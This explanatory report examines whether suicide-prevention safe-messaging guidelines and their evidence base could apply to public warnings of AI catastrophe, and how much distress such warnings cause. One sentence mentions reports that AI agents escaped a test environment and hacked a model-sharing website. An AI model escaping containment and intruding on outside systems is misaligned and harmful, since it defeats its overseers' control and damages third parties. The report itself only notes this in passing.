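# Applying suicide-prevention messaging guidelines to warnings of AI catastrophe

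## What safe messaging guidelines say and why they might apply to AI warnings

Safe messaging guidelines are advice on how to speak publicly about suicide in ways that lower the risk of further deaths and encourage people to seek help. Health agencies and charities write them, mainly for journalists and campaigners, based on research that links some kinds of coverage to more suicides and other kinds to fewer. Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may kill or disempower humanity now reach millions of people, some of whom are young, ill or already in despair. Some of the suicide-prevention advice might apply to these warnings too. For instance, an author could avoid presenting extinction as certain, or could tell frightened readers where to find support. But the guidelines were developed to address the danger that people will imitate a suicide, and much of the advice makes sense only for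 that danger.

### Who writes the guidelines, and for whom

The main international document is *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide that the World Health Organization produces with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. It is the fourth version since 2000. The guide is mainly for reporters, editors, photographers and others who work in the media, but it is also for anyone else who speaks publicly about suicide.

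In the United States, news organisations had long had guidance on messaging about suicide, but charities, businesses and foundations that published material on it had none, according to the Action Alliance's *Public Messaging*. The Alliance, a national partnership for suicide prevention, filled this gap with its *Framework for Successful Messaging* (2022), first launched in 2014. In Australia, the youth mental health organisation Orygen publishes *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023), which is for people aged 12 to 25 who talk to one another online about suicide and self-harm.

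A fourth document, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) manual on "crisis and emergency risk communication", is for officials who must address the public during an outbreak, a hurricane or a chemical release. It isn't about suicide, but its subject, telling people about a danger that is real and may be getting worse, is closer to what people who warn about AI are trying to do.

Most of this advice is voluntary. Thorn and colleagues head one passage "Guidelines, not rules", and the World Health Organization (WHO) encourages journalists without claiming any power over them, though it notes that some countries have written national reporting guidelines into their media codes of practice. The documents also rely on one another. SAVE's *Safe Messaging Guidelines* (2026), from an American suicide-prevention charity, refer readers to the WHO guide and the Framework.

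The guidelines rest on different kinds of support. The WHO's draw on more than 100 studies of media coverage and suicide, while *#chatsafe* depends more heavily on expert agreement. In *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) describe how they searched 149 journal articles, 52 other documents and six roundtable discussions for possible advice, then put 427 items to two panels, one of 29 professionals and one of 74 young people. They included an item only if at least 80% of each panel voted for it, and 191 items had passed after a second round. They describe this method as useful where stronger evidence is hard to get, and they want trials to follow. Anyone drafting a guideline for AI warnings would probably have to start the same way, by asking people who know the field and people whom the warnings have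 frightened.

### What the rules ask for

Most of the WHO's prohibitions guard against the Werther effect, a rise in suicides following certain media portrayals of suicide. The WHO asks journalists to leave out the method, the location, the contents of any note, and photographs, footage or links from the scene. They should keep the story off the front page and avoid repeating it. Headlines should avoid sensational language and, in most cases, the word "suicide". The WHO also warns against romanticising a death, presenting suicide as a common or workable answer to problems, and giving a single cause, since readers in a similar situation may identify with the person who died.

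Safe messaging guidelines already apply to anyone who mentions a suicide when writing about AI. An article that blamed a suicide on fear of AI would break the rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause, even if the fear were well founded. The guidelines apply less directly to a warning that mentions no suicide, because it has no method or location to withhold.

The WHO's positive advice is easier to apply to AI warnings. It encourages stories about people who got through a crisis, because such stories are associated with a fall in suicidal thoughts or deaths. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. The WHO also asks for accurate facts about suicide and prevention, care with celebrity deaths and bereaved interviewees, and support from editors for journalists who cover the subject. Every story should direct readers to a crisis line, service,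 peer group or guide for people in distress. These details should go at the end of the story or, better, at the beginning, and somebody should check them regularly. The list should be short, because a long one can overwhelm readers or leave them unsure whom to call.

All three suicide guidelines discourage making suicide look inevitable. The WHO lists the belief that suicides are inevitable as a myth that coverage should not repeat. Thorn and colleagues advise young people to replace sweeping claims about how many people are dying with a neutral statement that rates are rising, and to add that suicide is preventable. They warn that exaggeration can make suicide feel unavoidable and so "create a sense of hopelessness for vulnerable people". The Framework advises against any data or language suggesting that suicide is "inevitable or unsolvable".

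That last rule came out of a criticism that prevention campaigners made of their own work. Langford and Varia (2014), in *A New Tool for Safe & Effective Messaging*, presented the Framework to grant recipients shortly before its launch and showed them examples of existing campaigns, many of which emphasized the size of the problem, for example by stating the number of deaths each hour. Langford and Varia argued that together these campaigns conveyed the message "It's hopeless & there's nothing anyone can do." The campaigners had assumed that people who learn how big a problem is will want to help and will know how. Audiences may instead conclude that nobody can prevent it, or that it is too big for them to help with.

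The Framework's remedy has four parts. "Strategy" means deciding, before writing anything, who the audience is and what they should do; raising awareness is too vague to count as a goal. "Safety" means following the list of things to avoid. "Positive narrative" means including something that helps people picture prevention, such as an action they can take, a programme that worked or a story of recovery. "Guidelines" means using any more specific advice available for the audience or medium. Langford and Varia were wary of cheerfulness for its own sake, and warned on one of their slides that "Being positive" is not a strategy.

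The guidelines contain much less advice on content warnings, which are notices placed before material to tell people what distressing subject it contains. The WHO guide has no advice on them. Thorn and colleagues mention them as something a young person may choose to add, but the proposal did not get enough votes from the expert panels.

### What the CDC adds

In the introduction to its manual, the CDC's *CERC* (2018), the agency gives six principles for speaking in an emergency:

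- Be first, because people often stick with the source they heard from first.
- Be right, which includes saying what nobody yet knows and how officials are trying to find out.
- Be credible: don't give up honesty because there is a crisis.
- Express empathy, by acknowledging in words what people are suffering.
- Promote action, since meaningful things to do calm anxiety and give people some sense of control.
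- Show respect, particularly when people feel vulnerable.

The same introduction lists "paternalistic attitudes" among five pitfalls, so even an agency trying to manage how frightening news reaches the public considers it a mistake to talk down to people.

The psychology chapter of the CDC's *CERC* manual (2014) makes a distinction that the suicide guidelines lack. It defines hopelessness as the feeling that nobody can do anything to improve the situation, and helplessness as the feeling that one has no power oneself. A reader may believe that governments could stop a dangerous AI project and still feel personally useless, and telling that reader about treaties would not address the helplessness. The CDC wants communicators to prevent both feelings, chiefly by giving people something constructive to do, and it accepts purely symbolic actions, such as putting up a flag.

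The CDC chapter says that "an over-reassured public isn't the goal" and that officials should want people to be concerned and alert. It also says that officials should never promise an outcome they can't control, and that hiding or hedging bad news risks leaving the public confused and angry. An author who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could follow all of this advice without changing the forecast, though the CDC's demand that warnings give people something useful to do would be harder to meet than it is for a hurricane.

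AI warnings don't fit neatly into the manual's categories. The CDC separates ordinary risk communication, in which an expert who is not directly affected explains a hazard with little time pressure, from emergency communication, in which the expert is affected and the need is urgent. People who warn about AI believe they share the danger but disagree about how much time is left. Their readers tend to resemble the manual's distant observers more than its evacuees. After the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan, for example, some people on the west coast of North America thought they should take potassium iodide, which has dangerous side effects when taken unnecessarily. Communicators gave them other things to do, such as helping people in Japan or checking radiation levels at home.

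### AI catastrophe content and its audience

AI catastrophe content means posts, news, books, films or talks saying that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Much of it used to circulate among researchers, donors and officials, but it now reaches a wider audience, partly because campaigners intend it to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. People watching a science show have not sought out a discussion of extinction, and the sponsor can't know their state of mind.

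Some people who encounter AI warnings will belong to a vulnerable audience, meaning people more likely than most to be harmed by a message because of age, mental illness, a current crisis or isolation. The term is broader here than its counterpart in suicide prevention. The World Health Organization lists young people, people with mental illness, members of minorities, people who have attempted suicide and people bereaved by suicide, because these groups are more prone to imitation. Whether AI warnings harm the same groups is an empirical question that the WHO's list can't settle.

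The Framework helps set the scope of any guidance for AI warnings. Langford and Varia define public messaging broadly, including newsletters, fundraising and talks, but they exclude private conversations, one-to-one meetings with policy-makers and training for professionals. On the same principle, guidance for AI warnings would cover a video for the general public but not a briefing for a minister on extinction risk. It would not cover a technical paper at first, but might once a newspaper reports on it.

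That boundary also excludes the harm chatbots can do, which is the subject of much of the writing on AI and suicide. Chatbots can respond badly to a distressed user, deepen an unhealthy attachment or fail to direct someone to help. A typical example of this writing is the *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, which works on young people's mental health. The foundation asks that AI systems never encourage young users to hide suicidal thoughts from trusted adults, that safeguards hold up over long sessions, and that companies stop exploiting data on a young person's emotional state. These demands concern the design of a product that talks to one person in private, whereas a warning about AI has a human author and gives every reader the same words. A chatbot company could meet every demand in the letter without making any article about extinction less frightening.

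### A voluntary habit or an enforced rule

The proposal to borrow from suicide prevention has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, authors voluntarily adopt some habits. They avoid hopelessness cues, meaning wording that presents a bad outcome as certain or all action as useless. They include efficacy information, which covers what people can do about the threat, whether it works, and whether this audience is able to do it. They might also link to a support resource or open with a content warning. Nobody checks whether they do these things, and an author who thinks a particular habit would mislead readers can drop it. *#chatsafe* works roughly like this.

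In the strong form of the practice, someone other than the author enforces it. A newspaper could write it into its style code, a forum could hide a post until its author softened the wording, and a video platform could label or demote talk of extinction. Suicide prevention also has precedents for this, including national codes of practice. The World Health Organization wants news sites to switch off or moderate comments on stories about a particular suicide, and Thorn and colleagues tell young people to report unsafe content to the platform.

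Following the guidelines as a writing habit and enforcing them as a rule need separate arguments. The habit needs little evidence because it takes an author one sentence and helps a few readers. A rule that lets a moderator decide which forecasts are too bleak to publish needs much more, and strong evidence on suicide reporting is not automatically strong evidence for such a rule.

### Whether anyone has written such guidance for AI

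As of December 2026, no health body, newsroom, AI safety group or forum appears to have published safe messaging guidance for AI catastrophe content of the kind that the WHO guide and *#chatsafe* provide for suicide. A newsroom's private style guide might contain a line or two on the subject.

Existing work on communicating AI risk has other aims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied what engages the public and concluded that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. A campaigner could follow these findings closely and still upset a vulnerable reader, since a message about losing one's livelihood may frighten some people more than one about extinction.

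Zvi's *AI*, a blog post of practical advice for people worried about AI, comes closer to addressing distress. It cautions them against burning out or taking on long-term debt on the assumption that the world will soon end. But its advice is for people who are already frightened, and it places no duty on those who frightened them.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport addresses some of the people who issue warnings. Newport objects to AI companies publishing alarming accounts of what their own products may do while they go on building them, a practice Newport calls "doom trolling". Part of the complaint is that it damages people's mental health. Newport wants the companies to stop, but that doesn't help an independent researcher or reporter who believes the danger is real and wants to know how to describe it.

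## How media coverage affects suicide and whether guidelines help

Safe messaging guidelines are based on the idea that a news story can contribute to a suicide. A person is thought to see coverage of a suicide, identify with the person who died, learn of a method, start to think of suicide as normal or inevitable, and then act. Most of the rules are meant to interrupt one of these steps. For example, keeping a story off the front page reduces the number of people who see it, and leaving out the method prevents readers from learning it there. There is good evidence that suicides rise after some kinds of coverage, but researchers know less about which step matters most and have little evidence that guidelines reduce deaths.

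### From a story to a death

Researchers can't observe the whole process from reading a news report to dying by suicide, so they have pieced it together from studies of its separate steps. According to *The experiences of people bereaved by suicide regarding the press reporting*, the mechanisms by which coverage affects suicide remain unclear, but they probably include identification, copying other people's behaviour, and how easily a method comes to mind.

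The evidence on identification comes mainly from celebrity suicides. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 17% after reports of an entertainer's suicide, against 8% for other celebrities, some of them little-known regional politicians. They suggest that the public feels closer to entertainers. But most studies of entertainers were also studies of one very famous person, so the effect of being an entertainer could not be separated from the effect of fame.

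The evidence on methods is more direct. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* (Mestas and Arendt, 2024) describes interviews with people who had survived a suicide attempt by a method publicised in the press. Nearly all had learned of the method from the press.

Evidence that coverage makes suicide seem normal or inevitable is harder to find. But studies of individuals summarised by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues show that stories about suicide can lower mood and self-esteem and increase suicidal thoughts, especially in people who have considered suicide before. In one American survey, 4% of adults, or 9.4 million people, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so a story that affects only a tiny fraction of them could still add to the number of deaths.

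### Counting deaths after the news

In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips named the Werther effect after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide. People at the time of the novel reported that young men across Europe were imitating him, though the evidence is anecdotal. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on imitation in violent crime, recounts Phillips's finding that suicide rates rose after front-page coverage of suicides. It also describes later work by Gould and colleagues, who linked prominent newspaper stories, particularly ones describing a method, to the start of suicide clusters among adolescents.

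Phillips's design compares the number of deaths in a whole population before and after a story, so it can't show whether the additional people who died had seen the story. Anything else that changed in the same weeks could also have contributed. Most later work has the same weakness.

More than 150 studies have looked for a Werther effect, and reviewers who counted results came to different conclusions. Stack reviewed 55 studies and found that only 36% detected the effect. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, reviewed 56 articles and found that most supported a link, but warned that researchers may have reported their results selectively. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, covered 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a relationship that is "causal and real". Counting results reveals little about the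 size of an effect, and a small study can easily miss a real one.

The 2020 meta-analysis avoids this problem because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the numbers of deaths themselves. They found 31 usable studies and based their main results on the 20 with less risk of bias. They kept three questions apart:

- After media reports of a celebrity's suicide, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). This rests on 14 studies, which typically followed deaths for four weeks.
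- When the media reported the method a celebrity had used, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%), according to 11 studies.
- For general reporting on suicide, each additional article went with a rise of 0.2%, which chance could easily explain (the interval runs from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise). Only five studies addressed this, usually by looking at deaths on the following day.

The 13% figure may be somewhat high. Studies with unimpressive results appeared to be missing from the literature, which suggests that some went unpublished. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor, and keeping only the best of them lowered the estimate to 10%. The researchers also state that before-and-after studies can't establish causation, which is more cautious than Domaradzki's wording. Even 10% is a large change. For comparison, the researchers cite a 6% rise in suicides associated with the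 2009 financial crisis, though over a longer period.

The third result does not prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. The celebrity studies measured the effect of a major event, while the general studies measured the effect of one more article. If each article really raised deaths by 0.2% and the effects compounded, 50 more articles would raise deaths by about 10%. The general studies also combined harmful stories with neutral and helpful ones. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mestas and Arendt studied 14,638 Austrian articles spanning a century and found higher suicide rates when there was more coverage. Over so long a period, though, newspapers could also have written more about suicide because suicides had increased.

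### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

The 2020 meta-analysis left out fiction. The best-known argument about fiction concerns "13 Reasons Why", a Netflix series about a teenage girl who dies by suicide. Netflix released it on 31 March 2017, and it was the platform's third most popular show across 32 countries that year. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* cites a finding that suicide-related internet searches rose by 19% in the three weeks after the release. These included searches for methods and for crisis lines, so the rise could be a sign of harm, people seeking help, or both.

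Bridge and colleagues then examined monthly suicide figures for Americans aged 10 to 17. They found a significant rise after the release that was concentrated among boys and lasted for months. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, reanalyzed the same figures and found no such effect. Romer objected that a story about a girl's death should affect girls more than boys, and that suicide among boys was already climbing in 2016 and 2017. If suicides are already rising, a forecast based on earlier years will be too low, and every later month will appear to contain extra deaths. Once Romer removed the trend, the rise among boys in April was no larger than the rise in March, before anyone could watch the series. Girls showed a small increase in April that chance could explain.

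Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that boys could also identify with the main character's distress, and that boys account for most suicides at this age. They attributed the rise in March to Netflix's advance publicity. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that nobody who studies contagion would expect a promotional campaign to do as much harm as the show itself.

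Both sides accepted the number of deaths but disagreed about how many would have happened without the series. The data can't settle that because nearly everyone in the country could watch it at once. Studies elsewhere have not resolved this. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* describes one from Ontario, where Sinyor and colleagues counted 264 suicides among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, 40 more than they expected. But the increase was about the same in males and females, and deaths by the method shown in the series did not rise. Neither finding fits well with the idea that viewers identified with the girl and copied what they saw. In a 2022 study of Americans aged 10 to 29, Romer again found no effect after removing seasonal patterns and longer trends.

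Romer's objection about March seems strong, since Bridge and colleagues need an additional assumption to explain that month. But the figures don't show that the series was safe, and Romer allows that it may have harmed some viewers while protecting others. In 2019, with the question still unsettled, Netflix removed the scene of the girl's death after criticism from mental health and suicide prevention groups, as *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment* recounts in an argument against censorship.

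### Vienna and the effect of guidelines on deaths

The most frequently cited evidence on whether guidelines prevent harm from media coverage comes from Vienna. Suicides on the city's subway increased from 1984, while newspapers were covering them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and began talks with the press, asking newspapers to report these deaths less or not at all. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second half, and the numbers stayed low for years. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review that gives these figures, calls the evaluation well designed but unable to confirm causation.

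One reason for that caution is that the numbers of deaths were small, and the association acted when they were unusually high, so some fall was likely anyway. The original study also found no significant connection between individual clusters of deaths and individual news reports, which fits poorly with the theory that the reports were triggering the deaths. Finally, newspapers changed both how much they wrote and how they wrote it, so the case can't show which rule worked. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, found no other test of reporting guidelines at a single site.

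In 2007, Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck strengthened the case by comparing suicides across Austria in the 17 years before the guidelines with the 18 years after, allowing for existing trends. Suicides fell, and the change was clearest in regions where the press had cooperated closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. An unrelated national improvement should have shown up in the other regions as well. This is among the strongest evidence for guidelines, although regions with cooperative newspapers may have differed in other ways.

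Other countries have not matched Austria's result. Scotti Requena and colleagues searched for every study that measured suicides before and after a country issued guidelines, and found only three, the Austrian one and two from Canada. Pooled, the studies show 3% fewer suicides after the guidelines, with an interval from 16% fewer to 11% more. The researchers conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That seems reasonable given what the guidelines contain, but the pooled figure doesn't rule out harm. Several of the researchers were reviewing studies they had helped write.

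### Stories of people who recovered

The first evidence for the Papageno effect came from counts of deaths. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) sorted 497 media items by features such as main focus, prominence and whether they reported a method, then compared them with later suicide rates. Stories about people who had considered suicide and coped preceded a small fall in suicides, while reports describing a method preceded a rise. Testing many features on one set of articles makes a chance finding more likely, but Hawley and colleagues (2023) later found a similar pattern in Toronto, where suicides rose in the weeks after stories of death and fell in the weeks after stories of survival.

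Researchers can test stories of recovery in randomised trials by giving half of a group a hopeful story and the other half something unrelated. They can't ethically do the same with stories of death that they expect to cause suicides. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the individual data from eight such trials, six from Austria and two from Australia, with 2,350 participants in total. The hopeful material included newspaper articles, videos and a television documentary.

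Among vulnerable participants, a personal story of recovery reduced suicidal thoughts by a small amount, 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.39). Among all participants the reduction was 0.06, which chance could explain. The trials did not show that the stories made people more willing to seek help. When the researchers added trials in which a peer or a professional spoke, rather than someone describing their own recovery, the effect on vulnerable people shrank to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant.

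"Vulnerable" is a broad term in these trials. Four of them split participants at the median score for suicidal thoughts, so half of an ordinary sample counted as vulnerable. Four of the eight trials measured the outcome immediately after the story, and none measured it later than four weeks. After registering their plan, the researchers decided to focus on vulnerable participants. They disclose this, and the focus makes sense for suicide prevention, but it favours the group with the clearer result.

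Later trials are mostly encouraging. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 Austrian teenagers to watch either a boy's account of getting help or an unrelated video. Those who watched the boy's account had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards and were more willing to seek help, according to *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*. That paper also describes an Austrian trial of videos made by lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people about overcoming difficulties, in which suicidal thoughts fell slightly among transgender and non-binary viewers. Overall, it concludes that the results depend on the video.

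*Social media influencers and the Papageno effect* (Arendt, Till and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect, but its trial is also the easiest to criticise. The researchers showed 180 adults ten posts by a fictitious influencer who had survived a suicide attempt, and showed 174 others posts about boy scouts. Scores for suicidal thoughts, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell from 2.03 to 1.33 in the first group and barely changed in the second. But the researchers inferred suicidal thoughts from how little importance people gave to reasons for living, such as believing that they could find a purpose in life, and the posts consisted largely of such reasons. Participants answered the same questions minutes apart, before and just after reading the posts, so some of them may only have been agreeing with what they had read. The researchers also analysed only the 354 people who finished the study,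 out of 1,025 who opened it.

The trials are too small to show a fall in deaths, because suicide is rare. Outside the trials, Arendt and colleagues cite research in which suicides fell while attention to a popular song about a man who calls a crisis line was at its peak. A fair reading of the trials is that a well-made story of recovery slightly reduces suicidal thoughts for a short time in people who have them.

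Newspapers give a more accurate picture of suicide when they also report on people who recover from suicidal thoughts than when they report only deaths. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who coined the term "Papageno effect", told Nieman Lab that suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts, so recovery is "everywhere".

### Whether journalists follow the guidelines

Journalists follow some recommendations more often once a country has guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 14 studies of reporting quality and found that after guidelines appeared, articles were 56% more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and prevention, 33% more likely to leave out the method, and 16% more likely to avoid attributing a death to a single cause. Results for the other recommendations were uncertain. For example, stories of coping roughly doubled, but the findings varied so much between studies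 that the true change could have been a decrease.

Compliance is still uneven, even in countries with well-known guidelines. *Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines for the Suicide Deaths* examined how ten American newspapers covered the suicides of two celebrities. None reached a high standard, and they rarely or never followed 6 of the 14 rules. Coverage of the second death was better, perhaps because critics had objected to coverage of the first. According to *Assessing the Use of Media Reporting Recommendations by the World Health Organization*, compliance in leading Chinese outlets was mixed and did not improve between 2003 and 2015. In *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers*, Chun, Kim and Lee (2018) say that South Korean newspapers do not follow the guidelines well, and they describe the country as having the highest suicide rate in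 the OECD.

Training appears to improve reporting on suicide. In an experiment with 78 journalism students in Germany, written or video material about responsible reporting improved the news stories the students wrote (Scherr, Arendt and Schäfer, *Supporting Reporting*). Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr (*News for life*) sent a web-based campaign to German newsrooms, 22 of which took part. Their analysis of 4,015 articles suggested that reporting improved afterwards, and they also found what they call tentative evidence of fewer suicides. Newsrooms that agree to take part may already care about the subject, so reluctant newsrooms might change less.

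Canada is the most detailed example, and it shows that reporting can change a lot without a clear fall in deaths. In 2014 Canadian journalists wrote their own guide, *Mindset*, which suggested that imitation does not occur and that reporters should cover suicides the way they cover murders. Suicide researchers objected, and from November 2015 they held forums with editors and reporters, published separate guidelines, and talked informally with individual journalists. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared Toronto articles from before this effort with articles from after November 2018.

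| Feature of the article | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the method in the text | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Shows a photograph of the person who died | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| Lists sources of help | 1.1% | 28.0% |
| Gives warning signs of suicidal behaviour | 0.9% | 34.9% |
| Includes a message of hope | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| Gives a simplistic reason for the suicide | 8.7% | 20.6% |

The last row goes against the international trend, and the researchers found that detailed descriptions of a method, another harmful feature, may also have become slightly more common. Most of the coverage was also still about death. Of 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021, 55% told the story of a suicide or an attempt and fewer than 4% told a story of survival. Suicides in the Toronto area fell from about 70 a month to 62, but after accounting for unemployment, prices and population, Sinyor and colleagues could not distinguish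 the fall from chance. The later period also included the pandemic, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Some journalists resist the guidelines because they doubt the science, and Scotti Requena and colleagues think opposition in parts of Canada weakened the results there. They point out that Australia, which developed its guidelines with journalists and actively promotes them, has better compliance. For *Co-Creating Safe Suicide Reporting Guidelines with Journalists*, Geegan and Rhein (2026) interviewed 12 journalists in Kentucky about the barriers to compliance and involved them in drafting guidelines.

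### Which rules have the best evidence

The table ranks the main rules, giving most weight to studies that isolate one feature of coverage and measure deaths. Someone who cares more about proof of causation could put stories of recovery first, since only that rule is supported by several randomised trials.

| Rule | Best evidence | Tested singly? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave out the method | Deaths by the same method rose 30% after reports of a celebrity's method | Yes, in counts of deaths |
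| 2. Take special care with celebrity suicides | Total suicides rose 13% after such reports | Partly: the studies compare coverage with no coverage, rather than careful with careless coverage |
| 3. Tell stories of coping | Small, short-lived fall in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people | Yes, in randomised trials, but without deaths as an outcome |
| 4. Avoid prominent and repeated coverage | Rises in suicides after front-page stories; more suicides when there is more coverage | Partly: prominent stories usually concern famous people |
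| 5. Leave out the location | Vienna | No: newspapers changed several things at once |
| 6. Don't present suicide as inevitable or repeat myths about it | Links with later suicides in a few observational studies | Barely |
| 7. Avoid single causes, sensational headlines and details of notes | No pooled estimate of any effect on deaths | Mostly expert agreement |

The rule against presenting suicide as inevitable is the one that an author writing about AI could most easily borrow, but it is among the rules with the weakest evidence. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite earlier research in which suicides rose after coverage that presented suicide this way. But newspapers almost never say outright that suicide is inevitable. Sinyor and colleagues found the statement in one of the 669 Toronto articles they compared. A study with so few examples can hardly measure the effect precisely. Research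 on hopelessness as a risk factor also supports the rule, but that research is about a state of mind rather than wording.

A low rank doesn't mean that a rule is wrong. Suicides rarely have a single cause, so the rule against giving one is good journalism whether or not it saves lives. Rules of this kind resemble most of the advice in *#chatsafe*, which experts and young people approved by vote. Researchers could test more of these rules. For example, *The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention* gave readers the same article on suicide prevention with different headlines and pull quotes, and one version stressed that suicide is preventable. The same design would work for an article about AI, with one version calling catastrophe certain and the other giving a probability.

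## How much distress AI warnings cause

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

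Coxon's argument was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, not fake. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he also called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. But critics complained that he gave the public nothing to do.

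Two of Coxon's former colleagues then backed parts of the warning. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. These replies took away a common source of comfort for readers frightened by an outsider's warning, the hope that people inside the companies know better. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received his shares, which also made it hard to dismiss him as promoting the company.

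The thread had over 115 million views by 9 September. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by the next day. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million by 13 September. These totals count each time the thread appeared on a screen, so they include people who scrolled past and count repeat viewers more than once. But the warning clearly reached people who do not follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend who covers local arts asked Forlini in a group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it".

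Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before. Forlini suggests that the public was already anxious because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People were also worried about data centres and jobs. It is hard to say how much of the distress that autumn came from the thread, because the events that helped it spread were frightening too.

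### Parents and neighbours

KEYT's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), a syndicated CNN story, opens with Molly Kinder, who had left a research job to start an organisation concerned with AI's effects on work. Kinder was walking home in Washington after dropping her children off at school when she saw the warnings on her phone and stopped dead. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she told CNN. She already knew a good deal about how AI might disrupt society, so her shock must have come from thinking about her children rather than from learning that the technology was powerful.

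In the Chicago Sun-Times column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg mentions a neighbour who confided how worried she was and another who is storing freeze-dried food. Steinberg responded with jokes and asked a chatbot how it planned to kill everyone.

These stories show that some people were frightened and a few changed what they did. They can't show how many, because reporters writing about fear look for frightened people and have little reason to interview a parent who read the same posts and carried on as usual.

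### What therapists told the press

Therapists were among the first professionals to describe the reaction. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, said in a New York Times article of 1 October that conversations about AI had become a regular part of the working day. Thompson had never seen "an existential threat like this" as a clinician, and said that clients outside the technology industry were worried too. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports these remarks and those of Mark Wilkes, a therapist who wrote in the Deseret News about "techistential dread". Wilkes uses the term for the unease of not knowing whether a new technology will help people or threaten them, which is broader than a fear of extinction.

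Some of the distress therapists hear about has little to do with extinction. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan describes past clients and readers asking where they fit now and what they can offer that AI can't. A warning about human extinction might make that sense of worthlessness worse, but a redundancy notice or a demonstration of a new model could produce it on its own.

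A therapist can tell ordinary worry from illness better than a pollster can. But therapists meet people who have already sought help, and a client who brings up AI every week may have started therapy because of a divorce. Thompson also works in the region where AI companies are concentrated, so her clients may hear about the technology more than most people do. Coleman expects the number of people with such anxieties to "rise exponentially", but a handful of interviews can't establish a trend.

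### What surveys measure

Many surveys ask about AI so broadly that the answers don't show whether people are worried about catastrophe or about something else, such as spam or electricity bills. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several answers; 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned".

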